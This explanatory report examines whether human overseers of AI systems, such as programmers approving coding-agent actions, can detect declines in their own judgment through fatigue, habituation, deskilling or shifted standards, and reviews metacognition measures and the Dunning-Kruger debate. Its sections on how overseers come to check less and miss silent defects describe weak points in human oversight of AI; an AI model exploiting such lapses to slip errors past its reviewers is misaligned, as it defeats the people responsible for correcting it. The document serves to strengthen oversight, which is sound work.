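# Can human overseers notice their own declining judgment when working with AI?

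## What counts as noticing a decline in one's own judgment

An overseer is anyone who is responsible for checking an AI system's output or actions and can reject or correct them, such as an official reading a risk score or a programmer reading AI-written code. A Council of Europe document on automated decision-making describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. According to *Better together*, a legal article on fairness and oversight, overseers of high-risk systems are expected under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to understand and respond to anomalies in the output.

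Human oversight of AI works only while the overseer's judgment stays good, and that judgment may decline after months of checking work that is mostly fine. Overseers who can notice this can rest, slow down or ask for a second reader. If they can't, someone else has to detect the decline, and asking the overseers about it won't help much.

### What overseers decide

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who supervise coding agents (AI systems that write code and run commands on their own). Partway through a task, an agent may stop and ask to run a command, which the programmer approves or rejects. When the finished code arrives, the programmer accepts it, corrects it or escalates it to a second reviewer. Half of the respondents required a second reviewer for high-risk changes. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% chose,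 was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, careful code review was not clearly linked to careful approval of agent actions. Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, and its sample does not represent programmers at large. The result is still a reason to specify which kind of judgment is meant, because an overseer could keep reading code carefully while growing careless about permissions, and asking only about code review would not reveal that.

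Half of the respondents (51%) also found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A silent defect is an error in AI output that triggers no failed test or other visible warning. Approving one feels much like approving sound code because, at least for a while, nothing happens in either case. The job itself therefore provides little of the feedback people normally use to learn how well they are doing.

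### Four kinds of decline

Tiredness is the most familiar cause of declining judgment. Late in a long day, an overseer reads less closely and loses track of what earlier files contained, though rest reverses much of this. In Wu and colleagues' survey of programmers, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, although 83% of the sample said that agents had reduced their workload. One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it had changed how fatigue feels over a long week.

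Habituation is a drop in scrutiny after repeated exposure to output that seemed fine. The overseer may be rested and able, but has stopped checking carefully because earlier checks kept finding nothing wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the system's work at first, then letting it run once it seemed to be doing a good job. Habituation contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found both automation bias and complacent monitoring in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not cure the complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

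An overseer can also lose skill. Someone who no longer writes code or works through cases unaided may slowly lose the knowledge that made them a competent checker. Another interviewee said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, reports a field experiment in which students who had practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% worse without it than students who had never had it. That result concerns skill the students failed to gain, rather than skill an experienced person had and lost. Rest does not restore lost skill, and the overseer may never encounter the loss while the AI is there to help.

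Finally, the AI may shift the overseer's views. Koch describes an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. The experiment did not test whether people's standards of good work change, so it supports only part of the worry. If standards do change, an overseer could be alert, careful and skilled and still approve work they would have rejected a year earlier. They would also rate themselves by the new standard, and so would seem to be doing well. Of the four, this looks the hardest for overseers to notice in themselves.

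### Checking less on purpose

A fall in checking is sometimes good judgment. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when. In Lijo's model an AI draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, repairing it costs R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes of somebody's time later on. Checking stops being worthwhile when q falls below the threshold

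q† = κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate q is above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. A reviewer whose AI errs in 10% of drafts should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and will miss a defect in about 0.85% of them.

If the same reviewer wrongly believes that the AI errs in only 1% of drafts, the formula prescribes less than a minute of checking, and defects slip through in about 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many. This reviewer has lost no skill and isn't tired. If asked, they would truthfully say that they had decided to check less, but they don't know that the decision was a bad one. They are also unlikely to discover the mistake, because the evidence would have come from the checking they gave up. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts, all of them clean, to establish with 95%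 confidence that an error rate is below that 0.85% threshold. Few people who feel that an AI is reliable have nearly that much evidence.

The model is mathematical, and Lijo tested its predictions only on AI reviewers, so people may behave differently. When Lijo told one reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

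The interests of the overseer and the employer can also differ. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses another mathematical model to show that workers who weigh the effort of verification against their own rewards can rationally delegate too much and check too little from the institution's point of view, without any bias or confusion. The employer sees worse oversight, even though the worker has not failed to notice anything.

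People describe skipping the evaluation of AI output both by choice and without realising it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knew when they were skipping it, and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when really busy they might not even realise they were doing it mindlessly. A third noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewers had asked a dozen people to recall occasions when they accepted AI output without careful evaluation, and nobody can recount a lapse they never discovered. The interviews therefore show that unnoticed lapses occur, but not how common they are.

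Records of behaviour have the opposite gap, since they show what overseers do but not why. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have probably replaced approving each step with watching and interrupting when needed. Others may have come to check less without deciding to, and a log of approvals can't distinguish the two groups.

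### How to measure self-knowledge

Psychologists call a person's monitoring of their own thinking, including judging whether an answer is right, metacognition. They measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same person.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated reviewer who says "70% sure" about a hundred items is right on about seventy of them. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard formula. Sort a person's N answers into groups by stated confidence, and let group j hold Nⱼ answers with stated confidence fⱼ and a true share correct of cⱼ. Then

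C = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²,

and zero is perfect. Overestimation is cruder and needs only totals: it is the estimated score minus the actual score, when that difference is positive. (Some studies subtract the other way round. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people on loss of skill from AI assistants, a positive number means that people *under*estimated themselves.)

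Metacognitive sensitivity, which neither measure captures, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) explains as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, suppose a reviewer makes five judgments and rates their confidence in each on a five-point scale. Three are right, with confidence 5, 4 and 3, and two are wrong, with confidence 4 and 2. Pairing each right judgment with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right judgment has higher confidence in four of them, and one pair is tied, which counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

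Fleming and Lau give an example of poor calibration with perfect sensitivity. A person says "90%" on every question they get right and "80%" on every question they get wrong, and gets 60% right overall. Their average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. But their sensitivity, measured by AUC, is 1, because they are more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. An employer who knew this about an overseer could recheck the "80%" items and find every mistake.

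The AUC depends on how good the person is at the task, which makes it awkward for studying decline. Someone who is purely guessing gets some answers right by luck and cannot tell which ones, however good their self-insight. So when skill falls, the AUC should fall too, even if self-monitoring has not worsened.

The measure called meta-d′ deals with this. It starts from d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart. For a reviewer who sorts work into faulty and sound,

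d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 1.7. If the first figure drops to 60%, d′ drops to about 1.1. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect self-monitoring would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that this reviewer actually gave. Since the two are in the same units, one can divide them. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's confidence draws on all the evidence that went into the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it got lost on the way. If the declining reviewer's self-monitoring is intact, meta-d′ falls along with d′ and the ratio stays put.

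The meta-d′ ratio mostly corrects for task difficulty. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large existing datasets. On average, the AUC was 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest, while the meta-d′ ratio was only 0.18 lower. Rahnev recommends collecting at least 100 judgments per person to estimate the ratio, but even then one person's ratio on one day only weakly predicts their ratio on another. The correlation between days was 0.23 with 100 judgments and 0.42 with 400. The ratio can still be useful in an experiment that compares the same group of people under two conditions, but it is poorly suited to following a single overseer from month to month.

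Applied studies often have far less data per person. *Designing Against Deskilling* computed each person's AUC from a six-question test. The AUC is undefined for anyone who gets every question right or every question wrong, which excluded 64 of the 144 people in one group.

There remains the quantity that the title question is really about, tracking of decline: how far a person's self-ratings fall when their own performance falls. As a formula,

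tracking = (earlier self-rating − later self-rating) / (earlier score − later score).

The measure equals 1 when the self-rating falls by as much as the score and 0 when the self-rating doesn't move. A negative value means the person thinks they have improved when they have gotten worse.

### Two reviewers, eight weeks apart

Suppose an employer mixes into two reviewers' work some known-answer checks, which are items whose correct answer is already established, to measure how well they review. In week 1 and again in week 8, 20 of these items contain an error. Each reviewer catches 16 of the errors in week 1 and 12 in week 8, and estimates their total each time before seeing the result.

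| | Week 1 | Week 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by each reviewer | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Reviewer A's estimate | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Reviewer A's overestimation | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Reviewer B's estimate | 19 | 15 | −4 |
| Reviewer B's overestimation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A's self-assessment is exactly right in week 1, but A notices none of the decline, so A's tracking is 0/4 = 0. B is overconfident by three errors in both weeks but tracks the decline fully, at 4/4 = 1. A would appear to be the one with self-knowledge in a study that tested them only in week 1, or in one that averaged the two weeks, since A's mean overestimation is 2 and B's is 3.

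B's reports are more useful to an employer than A's. Once someone has measured B's habit of adding three, they can subtract it, and B's report of having slipped by four needs no correction. No fixed correction would make A's reports accurate. Evidence of overconfidence, however strong, therefore does not settle whether people notice themselves getting worse, because someone can misjudge their level and still be right about whether it is rising or falling.

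The numbers in the example are too small for real use. If the errors are independent, a gap of four out of 20 between two tests occurs about one time in six even if the reviewer hasn't changed, so an overseer who notices no decline might be right. With 80 seeded errors in each test, the same percentages would be hard to attribute to chance. The estimates in the example are also only totals, so they can't be used to calculate the AUC, which requires a confidence rating for every item.

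### What a decisive study needs

To answer the question directly, a study has to measure the same people more than once. Comparing long-time AI users with newcomers isn't enough, because the groups may have differed from the start.

Noticing a decline also requires an objective score each time, on material of equal difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues separate *perceived* oversight (how thorough and confident people say they were), *behavioural* oversight (what they visibly did to check) and *effective* oversight (whether they found and fixed the planted defect). Only effective oversight gives a score that can show a decline. The material has to be equally difficult because AI systems change. If this year's errors are subtler than last year's, a reviewer whose ability hasn't changed will catch fewer of them.

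A study also needs people to rate their own judgment each time it is tested, before they learn their results. If they are only asked at the end whether their judgment has got worse, they have to reconstruct how good it used to be, and someone who has not declined at all could answer "yes" out of a general unease about AI. Showing that working with AI *caused* the decline would also require a comparison group, but people could notice a decline without knowing its cause.

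Few studies score people's judgment, ask them to rate it, and do both more than once. Calibration research, including the work behind the Dunning-Kruger effect (the finding that low scorers overestimate themselves most), usually collects scores and self-ratings in only one sitting. Many experiments with AI have the same limitation, including those by Fernandes and colleagues, which Koch treats as the central evidence on AI and self-assessment. Fatigue experiments come closest because they test the same people rested and tired and ask them how they are doing, but the tasks seldom involve AI. Workplace records cover months of people's work but don't establish which of their approvals were mistakes. Surveys record people's beliefs about themselves but don't score their performance.

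## How well people judge their own performance, and the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

Psychologists have long asked people to rate their own ability and then tested them, usually with no AI involved. They mostly summarise the result as a correlation between self-ratings and scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that people who rate themselves higher always score higher, and 0 would mean that self-ratings don't help predict who scores higher.

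Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) and found a correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their measured performance. The lowest figure was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as telling whether someone is lying, and the highest was 0.63, for language competence. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, pooled 115 samples with 36,833 people and found a similar correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and tested intelligence. An undated meta-analysis of many kinds of task, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

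With a correlation of 0.3, one person's self-rating is weak evidence of their ability. If ability and self-ratings both follow a bell curve, an employer choosing between two reviewers by their self-ratings would pick the better one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Zell and Krizan also compared conditions, though some of their comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses. The correlation between self-ratings and performance averaged 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones. Ratings of a specific ability were more accurate than broad ones (0.28 against 0.18). Rating oneself after the task (0.29) rather than before it (0.27) made little difference, and Patzl and colleagues found no effect of order either. This is odd, since one would expect people to learn something about their ability by using it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people who think well of themselves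 experience the same task as easier, so doing it doesn't correct their self-ratings.

Feedback may explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. Language learners constantly find out how they are doing, whereas people who guess whether a stranger is lying rarely learn if they were right. Checking AI output is more like detecting lies, because the work is complex and reviewers get no sign that they have missed a silent defect. So 0.3 is probably too high for overseers, although none of the 22 meta-analyses covered them.

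Measurement error explains some of the weak correlation between people's self-ratings and their performance. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022), 281 people rated their own intelligence both on a questionnaire and as an IQ figure in one sitting. Even these two ratings correlated at only 0.65 to 0.76. Ten of Zell and Krizan's meta-analyses reported results with and without a correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, which is still low.

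Measures of metacognition itself are even noisier. Rahnev found that the meta-d′ ratio varies a great deal from day to day. The ratio is also very unstable for anyone who is close to guessing, because it divides by d′, which is then near zero. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested 151 people on visual puzzles and had to drop six with extreme ratios from that analysis, all of them poor performers. This makes the ratio hard to use for studying decline, because a reviewer who is getting worse is moving toward the level of performance where it becomes unreliable.

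### Hard tasks, easy tasks

A correlation between people's estimated and true scores cannot show whether they overrate or underrate themselves. If everyone overestimated their score by ten points, the correlation would still be 1. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves depends a good deal on how hard the task is, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three things that researchers had been calling overconfidence: overestimating one's own score, overrating one's rank among other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are exactly right. The first two tend to move in opposite directions. People overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and the reverse is true on easy tasks.

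The puzzle-solvers tested by McIntosh and colleagues showed the easy-task pattern of underestimating their scores but overestimating their rank. They scored 77.5 out of 100 on average and estimated 62.4. On average, they placed themselves at the 58th percentile, although the true average of a percentile rank has to be 50. This difference is a good reason to ask what kind of overconfidence a study measured before applying its findings to anyone else.

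Exam predictions show how little people adjust for difficulty. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, used data from 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their statistics grades halfway through the exam. The students had a reason to be careful, since anyone who came within three points of their grade earned a bonus point. The average prediction was between 37 and 40 out of 100 in each year from 2016 to 2019. In 2016, 2018 and 2019 the average grade was between 41 and 43, and students underestimated by about three or four points. In 2017, when the exam was harder or the class less motivated, the average grade was 33, and students overestimated by five points.

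*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians*, a 2017 experiment, divided its participants into three ability groups and found the most overconfidence in the weakest. Its explanation was that tasks strong performers find easy are hard for weak ones, so the hard-easy effect alone could make weak performers look especially overconfident, the pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

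### The 1999 experiments

For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on grammar, logical reasoning and the ability to recognise what is funny, then asked them how well they thought they had done. They sorted the students into four equal groups by score and plotted each group's average score beside its average self-estimate.

The line for actual scores climbs steeply because the scores define the groups. The line for self-estimates is nearly flat and lies well above the middle. In one test of logical reasoning, the bottom group scored around the 12th percentile and placed itself, on average, at the 68th. The top group underestimated its standing by a smaller amount.

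Researchers agree that this plot keeps appearing. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* found that across studies the lowest quarter overestimated their performance by 37 percentile points and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 20. Researchers disagree about Kruger and Dunning's explanation, known as the dual-burden account. It holds that judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so people who lack that knowledge write bad sentences and can't see that the sentences are bad.

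If this account is correct, an overseer who loses skill might also lose the ability to notice the decline. But as far as anyone knows, the students in the 1999 study hadn't lost any skill, and a simpler mechanism can produce the same plot of their results.

### How the plot appears when nobody lacks insight

Imagine a large population whose test scores follow a bell curve. Put the scores in standard units, so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Everyone forms a self-estimate by the same rule:

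self-estimate = 0.4 + 0.3 × score + noise.

The 0.4 is a general tendency to think well of oneself, set the same for everyone. The 0.3 is the correlation between self-estimates and scores, roughly the figure from the meta-analyses. The random noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.95 at every level of skill, which gives the self-estimates the same overall spread as the scores. Low scorers therefore have as much self-insight as high scorers by construction.

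If we sort this population into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning did, each group's average score follows from the shape of the bell curve. Applying the rule to that average gives the group's average self-estimate. The bottom group's average score is −1.27, so its average self-estimate is 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1.27) = 0.02.

| Group by score | Average score | Average self-estimate | Average overestimation |
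|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −1.27 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Second quarter | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Third quarter | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.78 | −0.5 |

The bottom quarter believes it is about average. The top quarter underestimates itself, but by less than half as much as the bottom quarter overestimates itself. If each person converts their self-estimate into a percentile, the bottom quarter places itself about 38 points too high and the top quarter about 16 points too low. Those gaps are close to the 37 and 20 points that the meta-analysis found in real people.

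The cause is easier to see after subtracting the score from the self-estimate. Average overestimation at a given score is

0.4 − 0.7 × score,

so it has to fall as the score rises. The slope comes entirely from the imperfect correlation (0.7 is 1 − 0.3) and the 0.4 lifts the whole line. If the general optimism is removed, the bottom and top groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If the correlation is set to 1 instead, everybody overestimates by 0.4 and the plot shows two parallel lines.

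*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the blog Replication Index, describes much the same demonstration by Phillip Ackerman and colleagues in 2002. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19 and sorted them into quarters. The bottom quarter had an average "score" of −1.22 and an average "self-report" of −0.21, an overestimation that would have been highly significant in a standard test.

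The derivation shows that the plot can appear without any difference in insight, so the plot alone can't support the dual-burden account. Low scorers might still have less insight, though people sometimes take the derivation to rule that out. Testing whether they do requires other evidence, and the two sides have argued for more than twenty years about what evidence would count.

### Two arguments called regression to the mean

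Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to press the statistical objection (Krueger and Kruger are different people). They repeated the experiment and tested possible measures of metacognitive skill, but none accounted for the errors. They argued that regression to the mean plus a general belief in being better than average was enough to produce the lopsided pattern, which disappeared when they removed either one.

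Their article combined two arguments, and Replication Index blames much of the later confusion on this. The first concerns unreliable tests. Some people land in the bottom quarter partly because they had a bad day, and if they estimate their score from their usual level, they will look overconfident when they were only unlucky. Researchers make this worse when they use the same test score both to sort people and to calculate how wrong they were, which critics call double-dipping. The second argument is the one in the derivation above, where the correlation is imperfect even though the scores contain no error.

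Kruger and Dunning answered the first objection in 2002. They granted that an unreliable test can contribute to the pattern, but reanalysed their data and found that it could not explain all of it. Joyce Ehrlinger, Dunning and others reached the same conclusion in 2008. In 2017, Jan Feld and colleagues used a neater method. They sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their predicted and actual marks on a new exam. The effect was smaller but still present.

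These results show that bad luck on the test can't fully explain the pattern. They don't answer the second argument, because using separate tests doesn't correct for self-estimates that are only loosely related to ability. Dunning has replied that calling the pattern a regression effect only renames it, because someone still has to explain why self-estimates follow performance so poorly. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but it could be something that affects everyone equally, such as a lack of feedback. In that case, the pattern could arise without any special deficit in low scorers.

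In 2006, Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman added task difficulty to the explanation. In their "noise-plus-bias" account, people who are unsure of their performance fall back on a common default, which can be too high or too low. If the 0.4 in the derivation is changed to −0.4, the bottom quarter overestimates by only 0.5 and the top quarter underestimates by 1.3, so the most skilled people misjudge themselves most. McIntosh and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern. Their participants underestimated their scores on average, and the errors were larger at the top than at the bottom. It is hard to see why a lack of skill would cause the errors when the default is too high but not when it is too low.

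Magnus and Peresetsky proposed another statistical cause. A student who normally scores 95 out of 100 can't predict more than five points too high but can predict much too low, and the reverse is true near zero. A model with random prediction errors and limits at both ends of the scale fitted their Moscow data almost perfectly. They concluded that no psychological explanation is needed. The good fit shows that limits on the scale can produce the pattern, but it doesn't establish that they are the real cause, because other models produce it too.

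### Tests that do without the quartile plot

If the classic plot can't distinguish the accounts, researchers need to test for something that the dual-burden account predicts and the derivation does not. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski suggested two such tests in 2020 and applied them to the measured and self-assessed intelligence of 929 people.

Both tests begin by fitting a line that predicts self-estimates from scores. If low scorers had less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more around that line. The first test, the Glejser test, checks this by comparing how far people fall from the line, in either direction, at different scores. In the population used in the derivation, that distance averages 0.76 at every level of skill, so the test would find no difference. Gignac and Zajenkowski found a correlation of −0.05 between measured intelligence and this distance, which is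 close to zero. The other test adds a quadratic term, which allows the line to bend. If insight improves with skill, the line should be flat among low scorers and grow steeper toward the top, but Gignac and Zajenkowski found that it was straight.

In a *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how they had converted people's answers into IQ points. Participants had compared themselves with other people by choosing one of 25 boxes. Gignac and Zajenkowski spaced the boxes evenly, from an IQ of 40 for the first to 160 for the last. That turned an answer of 20 out of 25 into an IQ of 135, a level that only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who picks box 20 more likely means they are ahead of about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112.

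Spacing the boxes evenly could hide the effect the tests were meant to detect, because it makes low scorers look more accurate and high scorers less accurate. If a person with an IQ of 84.5 picks box 10, even spacing gives a self-estimate of 85, an error of half a point, while Hiller's conversion gives 96, an error of 11.5 points. If a person with an IQ of 115.5 picks box 23, the error is 34.5 points with even spacing and 3.5 with Hiller's conversion. Hiller admitted having no direct evidence that people use the boxes as percentiles.

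The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), reanalyzed the data with Hiller's conversion and still found no support for the effect. This answers the objection for that dataset, but the general problem is harder to solve. Curtis Dunkel and colleagues tried to replicate the work in 2023 using two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four, and Hiller pointed out that they too had to assume how far apart the answers lie. Whether a line is straight or bent depends on that assumption. Hiller also noted that Gignac himself had since questioned whether the Glejser test suits this purpose.

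Results from other datasets are mixed. Hofer and colleagues found the effect in general, verbal and spatial intelligence using the traditional analysis, but with the two newer tests they found some support only for verbal intelligence. A study of creative ability states its finding in its title, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) applied the same models to a British study that has followed people since birth. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 and compared them with what the children had said about their schoolwork and how clever they were. They found the effect in both sexes, although males tended to overestimate themselves and females to underestimate themselves.

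This evidence does not settle the dispute. Some effect remains in the newer tests, but it seems to depend on the ability measured and the dataset, and it is less reliable than it appears in the classic plot.

### Are low scorers worse at spotting their own errors?

According to the dual-burden account, people who lack a skill can't tell which of their individual answers are wrong. Estimates of a total score are a poor test of this, because someone can estimate the total correctly by luck.

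Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, approached it by modelling how a sensible person would estimate their own score. Such a person starts with a belief about their general ability, notices which questions they seem to have got right, and combines the two. The model includes the chance ε (epsilon) of being mistaken about whether an answer was right. If p is the chance of answering correctly, the chance of *believing* that one answered correctly is

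(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

The first part covers right answers that the person recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers that they take to be right. A strong student with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 will believe that 74% of their answers are right. A weak student with p = 0.3 and the same ε will believe that 34% are right, which is close to the actual 30%. If the weak student's ε is 0.4, they will believe that 46% are right, an overestimate of 16 points that doesn't depend on vanity.

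The prior belief can also make low scorers overestimate themselves. In one simulation, Jansen and colleagues set ε to zero, so that people knew exactly which answers were right. Low scorers still overestimated their ability, because a rational person who gets a surprisingly bad result on ten questions attributes some of it to chance. Raising the prior shifts the line of self-estimates up, while raising ε flattens it.

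They then compared two versions of the model. One gave everybody the same ε, and the other followed the dual-burden idea by letting ε fall as the score rose. To test the two versions, they repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each, enough to examine the curve point by point instead of in quarters. The version in which low scorers misjudge their own answers more often fit the data better.

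This result became a main piece of evidence when the dispute reached *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, in March 2022. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala had argued that double-dipping and regression shape the pattern so strongly that the pattern is no evidence for the dual burden. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) replied that they had ignored the studies that avoid double-dipping, and that Jansen and colleagues had confirmed the original theory.

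McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, called the Jansen study promising but thought Dunning was reading too much into it. The extra assumption improved the fit only slightly, and mainly at the extremes of the range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their data by quarters, the two versions of the model were indistinguishable. A real difference in insight could therefore contribute almost nothing to the famous plot.

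Dunning had also offered examples that do not depend on dividing people into quartiles. The most striking involved 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, three recognised that they had failed, and that rose only to 17 after they watched themselves on video. This is alarming for anyone who relies on people to report their own failures, whatever the explanation. It is less decisive as evidence that poor performers have a special deficit in judging themselves, because noisy and generally optimistic self-estimates would also leave most failing students believing that they had passed.

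One critic, who worked with Edward Nuhfer on a series of studies, reported in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their ability. Dunning objected that these studies lost most of the detail by sorting students into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. A 20-point margin is a lenient standard for someone whose job is catching errors.

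Later that year McIntosh and colleagues published the most direct test, using an analysis plan they had fixed in advance. Participants chose between two solutions to each puzzle. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill, and in the next 90 they also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each puzzle. Measuring skill on separate puzzles avoided double-dipping, and the individual ratings allowed the researchers to calculate meta-d′.

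Less skilled people overestimated their rank more, as in earlier studies, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability measured by meta-d′, which correlated with performance at about 0.67. Both results favour Dunning. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which adjusts for how much a person knew, showed no reliable relation to performance (−0.15, with a margin of error that included zero). Poor performers knew less, but they used what they knew as well as anyone else did.

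The researchers then split the link between skill and overestimation into a part due to performance and a part due to metacognition. The performance part was −0.69 and the metacognitive part was 0.15, so metacognition slightly weakened the link.

These findings fit with Jansen and colleagues' better than the tone of the debate suggests. A high ε means that a person often misjudges single answers, and McIntosh and colleagues also found that weak performers misjudge theirs more often. They disagree with Dunning about what this shows. A person who doesn't know enough to find the right answer usually won't know enough to tell whether they found it, even if nothing is wrong with their self-monitoring. The weak reviewer's confidence is less informative either way, so an employer may not care much about the difference. But it affects the remedy, because teaching that reviewer the subject should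 help more than teaching them to reflect on their own thinking.

It is less settled whether weak performers are also too *confident*. In the puzzle study they were less confident than strong performers. Their average rating was 2.3, about the same as the best performers gave to puzzles they had got wrong, and McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriately humble. One could object that people who do barely better than chance should rate their confidence near the bottom of the scale. The researchers reply that people may reserve the lowest rating for answers they are sure are wrong. A scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain" can't settle this, because no rating on it corresponds to a 50% chance of being right.

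In contrast, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a newer conference poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), presents its results as support for the dual burden. The researchers gave 383 undergraduates a 20-item English test and asked them to judge each answer. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

The kind of task may explain the difference. People can usually feel when they are stuck on a visual puzzle, but someone who has learned a wrong rule of grammar applies it without sensing a problem. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest. People who don't understand compounding add £5 a year and confidently answer £200, when the correct answer is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala agree with Dunning that this sort of overconfidence can have a psychological cause. An overseer with a mistaken belief about what safe code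 looks like would make the same kind of error and approve faulty code without hesitation.

### What this leaves for overseers

Dunning ended his article by observing that people still misjudge themselves, whatever the cause. The statistician Andrew Gelman had made the same point in a 2021 blog post, *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* Even if regression explains the whole pattern, low scorers still overestimate themselves.

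An employer should therefore expect the weakest overseers to overrate themselves on average, without concluding that they are unusually bad at judging themselves. Self-ratings would be little help in finding them. With the numbers in the derivation, if one person is drawn from the bottom quarter and one from the top, the weaker person gives the higher self-rating about 29% of the time. Overestimation is less universal than the weak correlation between self-ratings and performance. It is common when people rank themselves against others and when the work is hard, but the Moscow students underestimated their grades in three years out of four.

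None of this shows whether an overseer would notice getting worse, because the Dunning-Kruger effect and the correlation of 0.3 both compare different people at one time. For example, four reviewers might catch 10, 12, 14 and 16 errors and estimate their totals exactly, which gives a correlation of 1 between estimates and totals. If each reviewer's total then falls by four over the next few months and their estimates stay the same, the correlation is still 1 because the gaps between their totals haven't changed, even though none of them noticed the decline.

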